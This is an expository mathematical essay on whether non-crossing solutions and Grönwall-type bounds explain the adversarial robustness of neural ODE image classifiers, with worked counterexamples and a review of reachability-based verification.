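# Non-crossing trajectories and time-invariance as arguments for the robustness of neural ODEs

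## Neural ODE classifiers, adversarial perturbations and why solutions do not meet

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network layer that transforms its input by solving a differential equation. The input sets the starting state, a trained network f gives the velocity of the state at each moment, and the output is the state at a fixed later time T. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) made such layers popular, although the basic ideas go back to the 1990s, as Kidger recounts in *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022). *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) reported that image classifiers containing a neural ODE withstood noise and deliberate tampering better than comparable convolutional networks. It attributed the advantage to the classical fact that two solutions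 of a differential equation with different starting states never meet. It also proposed a variant, TisODE, in which the velocity does not depend on time.

### From residual layers to a differential equation

Neural ODEs grew out of residual networks, deep networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A layer that receives the state z returns z + f(z), where f is a small network with weights of its own. Now put a step size h in front of the correction:

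z(t + h) = z(t) + h f(z(t), t)

This is Euler's method, the simplest numerical recipe for a differential equation: follow the current velocity for a time h, then compute the velocity afresh. A network of N layers with h = T/N covers the time from 0 to T. Subtracting z(t) from both sides, dividing by h and letting N grow without limit gives

dz/dt = f(z, t), with z(0) the input and z(T) the output.

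In a one-dimensional example with f(z) = z and T = 1, a single layer doubles its input, ten layers with h = 0.1 multiply it by 1.1 to the tenth power, or about 2.59, and the limiting differential equation multiplies it by e, or about 2.72. The flow map is the function that sends each starting state z(0) to its end state z(T). Time corresponds to the layer number in a residual network, and letting f depend on t corresponds to giving different layers different weights. Kidger notes that this usually makes the model more expressive. The common method is to append t to the state as an extra input, which for images means an extra channel.

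The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the convergence of residual networks to neural ODEs only formal. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) bounds the distance between a residual network's states and the solution of the corresponding neural ODE. The bound is tight, and it does not go to zero with depth unless the corrections vary smoothly from one layer to the next. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) gives conditions under which trained networks stay close to a neural ODE. A theorem about solutions of differential equations therefore does not necessarily apply to every deep residual network.

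A real gain in robustness would be a reason to prefer a neural ODE to a residual network for classifying images, but accuracy gives little reason to do so. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues measured a test error of 0.42% for their ODE network and 0.41% for a residual network. Kidger advises that ordinary residual networks are easier to work with for such tasks.

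### The three-part classifier

The flow map's output has the same dimension as its input, but a classifier has to turn an image into one score per class. Yan and colleagues therefore put the neural ODE between two ordinary components. The feature extractor, made of convolutional layers, turns the image into a stack of feature maps. The ODE block transforms that stack without changing its size, and a final component turns the result into scores. In their MNIST model, the extractor has two convolutional layers and the network f inside the ODE block has two more, all with 64 channels. The final component averages each channel over the image and uses one linear layer to turn the 64 averages into ten scores. The model has about 140,000 parameters, and T is 1.

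The ImageNet model uses group normalisation in place of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation, a common method, rescales features using statistics of all the images processed together, while group normalisation uses one image at a time. With batch normalisation, the velocity of one image's features would depend on the other images in its batch, so no single equation dz/dt = f(z, t) would govern the features of every image.

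This arrangement has become common. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (2025) has the same three components and describes earlier work as using a linear classifier. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, studied a simpler model, an ODE followed by a linear layer. In the three-part version, the extractor enlarges or reduces a change to the image before it reaches the ODE block, so any theorem about the differential equation applies to the ODE block but not to the extractor or classifier.

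### Adversarial perturbations and how attacks look for them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, formalize this in the usual way. Given a norm and a budget ε, an attack replaces the input x by x + ξ, where the norm of ξ is at most ε, and succeeds if the model's label for x + ξ differs from the true one. The model is robust at x with radius ε if no such attack succeeds. Image experiments often use the maximum norm, which allows every pixel to change by up to ε independently of the others.

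Robustness in this sense must hold at every point of a high-dimensional region, which has too many points to test them all by experiment. Three attacks recur in the literature on neural ODEs.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once, then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This would be the worst possible perturbation if the loss were linear in the pixels, but it may be far from the worst when the loss is curved.

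Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the image back to the nearest point inside. Runs usually start at a random point in the region, and restarting several times makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search and needs no gradients.

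A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound too high. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, a convolutional network trained on clean and noisy MNIST images kept 54.2% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 but 0.0% under PGD at the same ε. Their ODE classifier fell from 71.5% to 13.0%. The gap was wider for a convolutional network trained on FGSM examples, which scored 98.4% against FGSM and 5.3% against PGD. Where the loss is nearly flat or very jagged around an input, an attack that follows gradients can fail even when a misclassified image lies close by, so the battery of attacks includes a gradient-free search.

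### The amplification factor and the margin

Robustness can also be established without an attack. For any two starting states of the ODE block, the amplification factor is the distance between their end states divided by the distance between the starting states. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, use a constant C that bounds this factor for all pairs. Perturbations shrink as they pass through the block if C is below 1, but small ones may grow a great deal if C is far above 1.

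Whether the growth of a perturbation can change the label depends on the margin m(x), the highest class score minus the second highest. Let K be an upper bound on how much the whole network, from pixels to scores, amplifies a perturbation in Euclidean distance. A perturbation of size ε then moves the vector of scores by at most Kε. The leading score falls by no more than Kε and no rival rises by more than Kε, so the label does not change if 2Kε is smaller than m(x). Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, state the same result as a safe radius of m(x)/(2K). This condition is slightly cautious. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two leading scores tie, and the score vector lies at distance m(x)/√2 from it, so the label is safe whenever Kε is smaller than m(x)/√2.

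With a linear classifier one can make the comparison just after the ODE block, where the boundaries between classes are flat. Write d for the distance from z(T) to the nearest boundary, K₁ for the amplification of the feature extractor and A for the largest amplification factor of the flow map among the starting states that the perturbation can reach. The label is safe if

ε × K₁ × A < d.

If the extractor at most doubles distances, the ODE block at most triples them, and d is 0.6, then no perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change the predicted class.

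Robust inputs can fail the test. The stretching may run parallel to the boundary, where it does no harm, and the extractor and the ODE block may stretch most in different directions. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite earlier work that found products of layer constants too pessimistic to be of much practical use. A radius in the maximum norm also needs to be converted to a Euclidean length before it enters the inequality. For example, a change of 0.3 in each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a Euclidean length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4.

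Robustness depends on A relative to d, so a small A alone does not make a classifier robust. The dynamics f(z) = −z with T = 1 shrink every distance to about 37% of its original value, including the distances between classes, so the best boundary lies closer to each end state by the same factor.

### Uniqueness, and why solutions cannot meet

Nothing so far has used the fact that the middle of the network is a differential equation. The property that sets it apart comes from the existence and uniqueness theorem, which textbooks name after Picard, or Picard and Lindelöf. Suppose that f is continuous in t and Lipschitz in the state, meaning that a single constant L satisfies

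‖f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖

for all pairs of states and all times in [0, T]. Then for every starting state there is exactly one differentiable function z(t) on [0, T] that begins there and satisfies dz/dt = f(z, t).

Ordinary networks meet the condition because, as Chen and colleagues point out, finite weights and Lipschitz activation functions, such as tanh or ReLU, are enough. Some models switch between several sets of weights at fixed times, so f jumps in t. For these models, one can apply the theorem on each interval in turn and join the solutions.

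Without the Lipschitz condition, solutions can meet. If a state on the line moves towards zero at a speed equal to the square root of its distance from zero, the solution that starts at 1 is z(t) = (1 − t/2)², which reaches zero at t = 2. The solution that starts at zero stays there, so the two solutions meet at t = 2. This is possible because the square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite L exists.

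With the condition in place such a meeting is impossible. The proof, which Dupont and colleagues include in their appendix, runs the equation backwards. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ start at different states and that z₁(s) = z₂(s) = p at some time s > 0. Measure time backwards from the meeting by setting u = s − t, and let w₁(u) = z₁(s − u) and w₂(u) = z₂(s − u). Both functions satisfy

dw/du = −f(w, s − u), with w(0) = p.

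The right-hand side of the reversed equation is continuous in u and Lipschitz in w with the same constant L, so the theorem applies here too, and only one solution starts at p. So w₁ and w₂ agree for every u from 0 to s. At u = s this gives z₁(0) = z₂(0), which contradicts the assumption that the starting states differed.

The flow map is therefore one-to-one, so no two inputs to the ODE block share an output. Yan and colleagues attribute the robustness of their classifiers to this property. The proof shows only that z₁(T) ≠ z₂(T) and does not quantify the distance between them.

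### Integral curves and paths

This result is usually shortened to "trajectories do not cross", which is ambiguous because "trajectory" can mean an integral curve or a path. An integral curve is the graph of a solution in state and time, the set of points (z(t), t). A path is the set of states z(t) that the solution passes through, without the times. The theorem rules out two solutions being in the same state at the same time, so integral curves cannot cross. Two paths may still cross if the solutions pass through the crossing point at different times.

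In a simple example in the plane, the velocity is (cos t, sin t) at every point. Each solution travels once around a circle of radius 1 between t = 0 and t = 2π. If one solution starts at (0, 0) and another at (1, 0), their circles intersect at two points, which the solutions reach at different times. The two states always remain exactly one unit apart, so the amplification factor is 1 and the crossing of the paths does not affect robustness.

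When f does not depend on time, the paths obey a stricter rule. Over all past and future times, two paths either coincide or have no point in common. Suppose that one solution passes through p at time s and another at time r. Because f is time-invariant, both solve the same equation from the same starting state, so by uniqueness they continue identically from p. The reversed equation gives the same result for the past. One solution is therefore a copy of the other, shifted in time by s − r.

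Kuehn and Wöhrer trained both kinds of model to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. The time-invariant model used a single, more complex velocity field throughout. The other applied five simple fields in sequence, so its solutions could more easily return to regions they had already visited. Both models separated the classes accurately, despite the stricter constraint on paths in the time-invariant model.

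Different inputs can also lie on the same path. If a solution starts at a and reaches b some time later, then a solution starting at b follows the same path, ahead of the one from a. Kuehn and Wöhrer observe that the model may still put a and b in different classes, because the label depends only on each solution's state at time T. For example, if the velocity is 1 everywhere on the line and T = 1, the inputs 0 and 1 share a path and end at 1 and 2, so a boundary at 1.5 gives them different labels.

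## The argument from non-crossing trajectories, in one dimension and in many

To get from uniqueness to robustness, Yan and colleagues use a picture in which the state is a single number. Let z₁(0) be the feature of a correctly classified image, and let z₂(0) and z₃(0) be two other starting states close to it, one on each side. A perturbation replaces z₁(0) by a nearby starting state w(0) that also lies between the two neighbours. Their argument has four steps:

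1. Two solutions with different starting states are never in the same state at the same time.
2. The perturbed solution w therefore stays between z₂ and z₃ at all times.
3. The end states z₁(T) and w(T) both lie between z₂(T) and z₃(T), so they differ by at most |z₃(T) − z₂(T)|.
4. A small perturbation therefore changes the output only a little, and the classifier is robust.

They add that a convolutional network has no such bound, and conclude that neural ODE classifiers are "intrinsically robust". The argument does not cover the feature extractor, for which they rely on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, to stop a small change in the image from becoming a large change in the features.

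### On a line, solutions keep their order

The uniqueness theorem proves step 1 in any number of dimensions. Step 2 is also correct when the state is a single number. The difference z₃(t) − w(t) changes continuously and starts positive, so it could become negative only by passing through zero, where the two solutions would meet. The same reasoning applies to the lower neighbour. Step 3 follows because two numbers in the same interval differ by at most its length.

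These three steps rule out some functions that an ordinary network can approximate. One is sin(50πz), which maps 0 and 0.02 to 0 but maps 0.01 to 1. No one-dimensional neural ODE can do this, because its flow map is strictly increasing.

Step 4 does not follow. It needs z₂(T) and z₃(T) to be close together, and nothing in the first three steps limits the distance between them. The neighbours are themselves slightly perturbed inputs, so anyone who assumes that they end close together has assumed the conclusion. Take

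dz/dt = 5z, with T = 1.

The solutions are z(t) = z(0)e^(5t). The Lipschitz constant is 5, so solutions are unique, and they keep their order because e^(5t) is positive. Yet an initial gap of 0.01 between two solutions grows to 0.027 at t = 0.2, 0.20 at t = 0.6 and 1.48 at t = 1, a factor of e⁵, or about 148. With dz/dt = −5z, which has the same Lipschitz constant, the same gap shrinks to 0.00007 by t = 1. Steps 1 to 3 hold for both equations, so they cannot establish whether the dynamics magnify or suppress a perturbation.

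Non-crossing does not bound the amplification factor. Let φ be any smooth increasing function whose slope always lies between, say, 0.001 and 1,000. Plot time horizontally and state vertically, and join each starting state x at time 0 to φ(x) at time 1 by a straight line. A line that starts lower also ends lower, so no two lines cross, and exactly one line passes through each point in between. The slopes of the lines define a velocity f(z, t) that is Lipschitz in z and has flow map φ. In one dimension, then, "solutions do not cross" means that the flow map is increasing, and an increasing function can be arbitrarily steep.

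The contrast with convolutional networks is also weaker than it looks. A convolutional network with finite weights and Lipschitz activations cannot amplify a perturbation by more than the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. That bound may be enormous, but it follows from the weights and activations, whereas finding the value of |z₃(T) − z₂(T)| requires solving the equation for both neighbours.

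One can repair step 4 by stating it in terms of labels instead of distances. Pandey, Chasmai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs*, use neural ODEs to outline organs in medical scans from a handful of labelled examples. They add the premise that training brings the features of examples from the same class closer together. Suppose that z₂ and z₃ are two such examples and that both end on the correct side of the decision boundary. Every input between them must then end on the correct side too, however far apart the two examples end. This argument is valid in one dimension, but it protects only inputs between two correctly classified examples, and any other increasing function would protect them equally well.

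### From two dimensions on, a solution can go round its neighbours

A point on a line cuts the line in two. Removing two points from a plane, or two thousand, leaves the plane in one piece, so finitely many neighbours no longer confine the solution that starts among them. An example in which the x-coordinate never changes is

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = cos(50πx), with T = 1.

The original input starts at (0, 0) and its neighbours at (−0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0). The neighbours do not move, because the cosine is zero there, while the original travels to (0, 1). A perturbed input at (0.005, 0) ends at about (0.005, 0.71), which is 0.29 from the original's end state, while the neighbours are still only 0.02 apart. The inequality in step 3 therefore fails here by a factor of nearly 15, although no two solutions meet.

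The same construction works for functions other than a cosine. Let x be a whole image, let y have one coordinate per class, all starting at zero, and let dy/dt = g(x), where g gives the class scores of some ordinary network. At T = 1 the state is (x, g(x)), and a linear classifier can read off the scores. If g comes from a convolutional network that every attack fools, the neural ODE gives the same scores and has the same adversarial examples, even though its solutions are unique and never cross. Non-crossing therefore cannot guarantee more robustness than the most fragile Lipschitz network has. Training may find gentler dynamics than these, but any robustness would then come from that gentleness, not from non-crossing.

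Enclosing a solution takes a closed curve of neighbours in the plane and a closed surface in higher dimensions. Step 2 is true when the neighbours form such an enclosure. Dupont and colleagues show that the flow map is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, use the standard property that such maps carry the boundary of a closed and bounded set onto the boundary of its image, and the interior onto the interior. A solution that starts inside a sphere of neighbours therefore stays inside the moving surface that their solutions form. Its end state can deviate by at most the diameter of that surface at time T.

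The surface, however, can stretch. Consider

dx/dt = 5x, dy/dt = −5y, with T = 1.

The flow map multiplies x by e⁵ and y by e⁻⁵, so a disc of radius 0.01 around the origin becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 1.48 and 0.00007. Every solution that started inside the disc ends inside the ellipse, no two solutions have met, and the area is unchanged because the two factors multiply to 1. But a perturbation of 0.01 in the x-direction has grown 148-fold.

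An attacker needs only one stretched direction. If a 1,000-dimensional state space has a single such direction, a random perturbation typically has about 3% of its length along it, while a gradient-based attack can put nearly all of its length there. A model can therefore look stable under random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

The Lorenz system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection, is the best-known case of unique solutions that separate exponentially:

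dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The right-hand sides are Lipschitz on every bounded region, and solutions that start in a suitable bounded region never leave it, so they are unique and cannot meet. Volumes shrink by a factor of about 860,000 per unit of time. Even so, nearby solutions typically move apart at an average rate of about e^(0.9t), until the gap is as large as the region allows. A difference of one millionth grows to about 1 after roughly 15 units of time. The average growth over a single unit is only about 2.5-fold, but a network with T = 1 can still produce the larger growth, because multiplying f by 15 makes the state follow the same path 15 times as fast, and the size of f depends on training.

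### Cooperative dynamics and the enclosing box

In any number of dimensions, two solutions enclose every solution that starts between them if the dynamics are monotone. Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, calls dynamics monotone if x(0) ≤ y(0) implies x(t) ≤ y(t) at every later time, for any two solutions x and y. Here x ≤ y means that no component of x is larger than the corresponding component of y. Dynamics that are monotone under this ordering are usually called cooperative. Dynamics are cooperative exactly when no off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian of f, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ, is ever negative.

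To see why order is preserved, suppose that x is below y and that component i of x has just caught up with component i of y. Every other component of y is still at least as large as that of x. Since fᵢ does not decrease when the other components increase, yᵢ is rising at least as fast as xᵢ, so xᵢ cannot overtake it. The diagonal entry ∂fᵢ/∂zᵢ does not matter, because xᵢ and yᵢ are equal at that moment.

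If the dynamics are cooperative, every solution that starts in a box around the original starting state, with lowest corner a and highest corner b, ends in the box whose corners are the end states of a and b. This is a valid many-dimensional form of steps 2 and 3. Non-crossing alone does not guarantee it. The rotation dx/dt = −πy, dy/dt = πx turns the plane by half a circle in one unit of time. The origin stays fixed and (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), so the order of the two points reverses without their trajectories crossing. The rotation fails the test because one off-diagonal entry of its Jacobian is −π.

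Step 4 fails even with cooperative dynamics. The equations that stretched the disc are cooperative, because both off-diagonal entries of their Jacobian are zero, and they turn a square with sides of 0.02 into a rectangle of 2.97 by 0.00013. The two corners still bound every trajectory that starts in the square, but the box between them becomes 148 times as long.

Trained networks will rarely be cooperative. A state with 1,000 components gives a Jacobian with 999,000 off-diagonal entries, and all of these must be nonnegative at every state. For a network of the form f(z) = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, nonnegative entries in both weight matrices are sufficient, but ordinary training produces weights of both signs.

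Coogan's tutorial describes a way round this called mixed monotonicity. It replaces f(z) by a function d(z, v) of two states, with d(z, z) = f(z). Each component of d must not decrease when the other components of z increase, and must not increase when any component of v increases. Let l be the lowest corner of a box and u the highest, and solve

dl/dt = d(l, u), du/dt = d(u, l).

This system has twice as many components as the original, and one solution yields a box that contains every end state. Under mild conditions every system has such a function d, but the box can be far larger than the set it encloses. For the half-turn, the tightest choice of d makes the box's width grow at a rate of π times its height, and its height at π times its width. Each side of a square box then grows by a factor of e^π, about 23, while the flow map itself preserves every distance.

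### Where non-crossing is useful: checking only the boundary

Boxes of this kind are used in reachability analysis, which computes a region guaranteed to contain every end state reachable from a given set of starting states. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, applied the method to two small neural ODEs, a two-dimensional spiral and a five-dimensional system with an attracting fixed point. The method needs only upper and lower bounds on the entries of the Jacobian. On the spiral, it took about a thirtieth of the time of CORA, a tool that encloses states in more flexible shapes called zonotopes. Its fit was much looser, scoring 24.59 against CORA's 1.61 on a measure where lower is tighter.

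Liang and colleagues use non-crossing to reduce the set of starting states that a verification tool has to follow. They want to verify that every output for a given set of inputs lies in a safe region. The exact set of outputs usually can't be computed, so verification tools compute a larger set that contains it, and the excess accumulates from one step to the next. Large input sets make this worse. Because the flow map carries the boundary of the input set to the boundary of the output set, the tool can follow the input set's boundary alone.

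This gives a robustness result for classifiers that does depend on non-crossing. If a linear classifier follows the ODE block, the end states that receive a given label form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A convex region that contains a closed surface also contains everything within that surface. So if every starting state on the surface of a ball receives the correct label, every starting state inside the ball does too. On a line the surface consists of two points, which is why two training examples were enough there, but in a plane it is a circle, which no finite set of training examples can cover. The result applies to balls of features rather than balls of images, because the feature extractor need not be one-to-one.

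The computational saving shrinks as the dimension rises. Cutting each side of a square into ten gives 100 small squares but only 40 boundary segments. In n dimensions there are 10ⁿ cells and 2n × 10ⁿ⁻¹ boundary pieces, and the two counts are equal at n = 5. The boundary pieces are still flat in one direction, so the enclosing shapes start out smaller.

Results from Sayed and colleagues fit this pattern. On the spiral, following only the boundary improved the box method's score from 24.59 to 12.05 and CORA's from 1.61 to 1.15, but roughly quadrupled both methods' computing time. On the five-dimensional system, it left the box method's scores unchanged and took more than eight times as long. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) has since presented a toolbox for verifying neural ODEs, intended for controllers and automated classifiers.

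Preserving order does not guarantee that an enclosure is small enough to be useful. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses networks that are mixed-monotone by construction, so two forward passes give an enclosure of the output, and the training objective minimises the size of that enclosure directly. The paper also proves that when one writes a function as the difference of two increasing ones, the smallest possible enclosure is as large as the function's total variation, which for a function of one input is the sum of all its rises and falls.

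### Nested classes force the flow to stretch

Besides failing to help, non-crossing can make a classifier more fragile. Dupont and colleagues begin with the task of sending −1 to 1 and 1 to −1 on the line. The two solutions would have to cross, so no neural ODE on the line can do it. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) gives essentially the same example, the map from x to −x. When Dupont and colleagues trained a model on the swap, it sent all inputs close to zero, which is the best available compromise under a squared error. A residual network can learn the swap because its states move in jumps.

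In the plane, a flow can swap two points, as the half-turn shows, but it cannot make nested classes linearly separable. Suppose one class fills a disc and the other a ring around it. A linear classifier can separate them only if the flow map moves them to opposite sides of a straight line. But the image of the ring always surrounds the image of the disc, so any half-plane that contains the whole image of the ring also contains the image of the disc. A neural ODE with a linear classifier therefore cannot label both classes correctly everywhere, and the same proof works in every dimension.

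A model trained on a finite sample can still classify every training example correctly by moving the disc out through a gap between sampled points of the ring. In experiments by Dupont and colleagues, the flow first pushed the disc against the ring and stretched it, then broke through. The number of times the solver evaluated f rose sharply, and the model generalised poorly. When they removed slices of the plane from the training data, the ordinary neural ODE did much worse on held-out points than on training points, presumably because its flow had used the gaps.

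The convexity argument gives a lower bound on the stretching that a gap requires. Suppose that every point of the ring lies within a distance s of some training example from the ring, and that the flow map puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary, at least a distance d from it. Any circle within the ring that goes round the disc encloses the disc's training examples, which end at least d into the disc's side. By the convexity argument, some point b of the circle must also end at least d into that side, which is the wrong side for b. A training example from the ring within s of b ends at least d into the correct side. The two points start at most s apart and finish at least 2d apart, so the amplification factor between them is at least 2d/s.

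With d = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the distance between some pair of nearby inputs grows by a factor of at least 20. Collecting more data reduces s and raises this minimum, as long as the model still fits all its examples with the same margin d. The point b is also an adversarial example, because it belongs to the ring and lies within s of a correctly classified point there, but receives the wrong label. An ordinary network could avoid this by folding the plane, so for nested classes non-crossing itself guarantees that some inputs are misclassified.

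Dupont and colleagues remove this obstacle by appending zeros to the input, which gives the flow extra dimensions so it can lift the disc out of the plane and separate it from the ring with little stretching. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this raised test accuracy from 53.7% to 60.6% with the same number of parameters. Without the extra dimensions, the solver for a model that overfitted MNIST could need time steps too small for the computer to represent.

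These models applied the ODE directly to the pixels. In the classifiers of Yan and colleagues, the ODE acts on 64 channels of features, which gives it more room. The feature extractor can also fold its input, so classes that are nested among the images may no longer be nested when they reach the ODE block. The lower bound of 2d/s applies to that block only if the classes are still nested there.

### Who repeats the argument and who rejects it

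Yan and colleagues come close to conceding the gap in step 4. Immediately after the argument, they write that the key to robustness is controlling the difference between neighbouring integral curves. They cite the general exponential bound on that difference and introduce TisODE to reduce it. Neither would be necessary if non-crossing already kept neighbouring curves together. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), nevertheless repeats the passage with its conclusion unchanged.

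Pandey and colleagues state as fact that, because integral curves do not intersect, perturbing the input of a neural ODE leads to small changes in the output, whereas the output of a convolutional network is unpredictable. They also mention a rival explanation, that solvers with adaptive step sizes hide useful gradients from attacks. Their model cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it trains on features with added noise and has two further loss terms that keep perturbed and unperturbed features close together. Either the noise or the loss terms could produce robustness without non-crossing.

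In their literature review, De Marinis and colleagues also restate the sandwich argument without objection, including the claim that residual networks lack such a bound. Their own analysis does not use the argument. They remark that standard training generally does not keep the amplification of perturbations moderate, so they alter the trained weights to limit it. The need for this change is hard to reconcile with intrinsic robustness.

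Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, reject the inference outright, arguing that non-intersection does not guarantee that a small perturbation of the starting state leads to a small change at a later time T. They dispute the explanation but not the experiments, and they repeat in their abstract that neural ODEs are intrinsically more robust than ordinary networks. They instead ask that features start near a stable equilibrium, a state where the velocity is zero and towards which all sufficiently close solutions converge. A perturbation near such a state eventually dies away, which is the kind of claim about distance that step 4 needed.

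## How far apart neighbouring solutions can move: Grönwall's inequality and sharper bounds

The Lipschitz condition that makes solutions unique also limits how fast they can separate. Grönwall's inequality gives this limit, and Yan and colleagues cite a version of it from *The Gronwall Inequality*, Howard's (1998) notes from a graduate course. It supplies the bound missing from step 4 of their argument, but that bound grows exponentially with the integration time.

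### A floor and a ceiling

Let z₁ and z₂ be two solutions of dz/dt = f(z, t), and let r(t) be the Euclidean distance between them at time t. The square of the distance is easier to differentiate:

d(r²)/dt = 2 ⟨z₁ − z₂, f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding components. Its absolute value is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first length is r, and the Lipschitz condition limits the second to Lr, so

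−2L r² ≤ d(r²)/dt ≤ 2L r².

In other words, r changes at a rate between −Lr and Lr. To turn this into a statement about distances, multiply r² by e^(−2Lt). The derivative of the product is e^(−2Lt) times (d(r²)/dt − 2L r²), which is never positive, so the product never rises above its starting value r(0)². Multiplying by e^(2Lt) instead gives a quantity that never falls below r(0)². Taking square roots at t = T gives both halves of the result:

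r(0) e^(−LT) ≤ r(T) ≤ r(0) e^(LT)

The right-hand half is the Grönwall bound. Grönwall published the inequality in 1919, in a note on how the solutions of a system of differential equations depend on a parameter. Howard differentiates r, which can have a corner where it reaches zero. A revised version of the notes, Howard (2025), explains that these corners don't invalidate the argument because r is differentiable at almost every time. *Grönwall's inequality*, in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics for the proof checker Lean, contains a computer-checked proof.

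The left-hand half of the inequality is a quantitative version of non-crossing. If r(0) is positive, r(T) is at least r(0)e^(−LT), which is also positive, so the two solutions cannot have met. With L = 5 and T = 1, solutions that start 0.01 apart end at least 0.00007 apart. *Graphical Residual Flows* (2022) gives the equivalent result that neither the flow map nor its inverse can enlarge a distance by a factor of more than e^(LT). The limit on the inverse gives the lower bound. In the example, e^(LT) is about 148, so the inverse stretches distances at most 148-fold, which means the flow map shrinks them at most 148-fold. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) uses this conversion for invertible networks in general.

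An adversarial perturbation does damage by making r(T) large, so robustness requires an upper bound on r(T). A lower bound only stops r(T) from becoming too small, which works against robustness to some extent because it limits how strongly the flow can suppress a perturbation.

This matters when L is very small. Matzakos (2026), in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs*, studies networks whose tanh units operate on the flat parts of their curve. If the inputs to a layer of tanh units all have absolute value 3 or more, the slopes there are below 0.01. The Lipschitz constant of f in that region is at most the product of these slopes and the norms of the weight matrices. If the norms multiply to 25, L is at most 0.25, and for T = 1 every amplification factor lies between 0.78 and 1.28, so perturbations can neither grow nor shrink much. Matzakos offers this as the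 reason neural ODEs with tanh units could not reproduce the rhythmic activity of a standard neuron model. The same models succeeded with SiLU, an activation function that does not flatten out for large positive inputs.

### Only the product LT matters

The ceiling rises quickly:

| LT | Floor e^(−LT) | Ceiling e^(LT) | Largest starting gap certain to end no larger than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.037 |
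| 5 | 0.0067 | 148 | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,026 | 0.0000045 |

An MNIST perturbation of 0.3 in every pixel has Euclidean length 8.4. If the feature extractor does not enlarge it, the end state would have to lie about 1,250 units from the nearest decision boundary to guarantee the label at LT = 5, and 23 units away at LT = 1.

Yan and colleagues set T to 1, which looks like a short time, but T has no meaning apart from the speed of the dynamics. Let z(t) be a solution on [0, T], choose a positive number c, and define w(s) = z(cs). Then

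dw/ds = c f(w, cs),

and w reaches the state z(T) at s = T/c. The flow map is exactly the same as before, while the Lipschitz constant has become cL and the integration time T/c. A model with L = 1 and T = 10 is therefore equivalent to one with L = 10 and T = 1. If f ends in a linear layer, training can make this change by multiplying the weights and biases of that layer by ten. A short integration time protects against perturbations only if something else holds L down.

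The L in the inequality can be specific to a region or vary with time. *Global Gronwall Estimates for Integral Curves on Riemannian Manifolds* (Kunzinger, Schichl and colleagues, 2006) extends the inequality to curved spaces and restates the version for ordinary space that replaces L with the largest norm of the Jacobian on a bounded region around both solutions. If L varies with time, the exponent LT becomes the integral of L(t) from 0 to T, so a brief period of steep dynamics increases the bound less than it would if the largest L were used for the whole interval.

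The bound can be useful when L is kept small. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) repairs degraded images by solving a learned differential equation from time 0 to time 1, starting from a state determined by the degraded image. If the Lipschitz constant of the velocity is at most ρ, Grönwall's inequality limits the distance between two restored images to e^ρ times the distance between their starting states.

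Yan and colleagues do not use this approach because, they write, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is very difficult to bound directly. The product of the Lipschitz constants of f's layers is an upper bound, but it is often loose, and Grönwall's inequality puts it in an exponent. Overestimating L by a factor of two squares the exponential factor, so 148 (e^5) becomes 22,026 (e^10).

In the MNIST model, each convolution inside f is followed by group normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a group of features and divides by their standard deviation. Halving the convolution's weights and biases therefore leaves the result almost unchanged, so weight decay on those parameters does little to lower L. Where the features in a group are nearly equal, dividing by their small standard deviation can also make f very steep.

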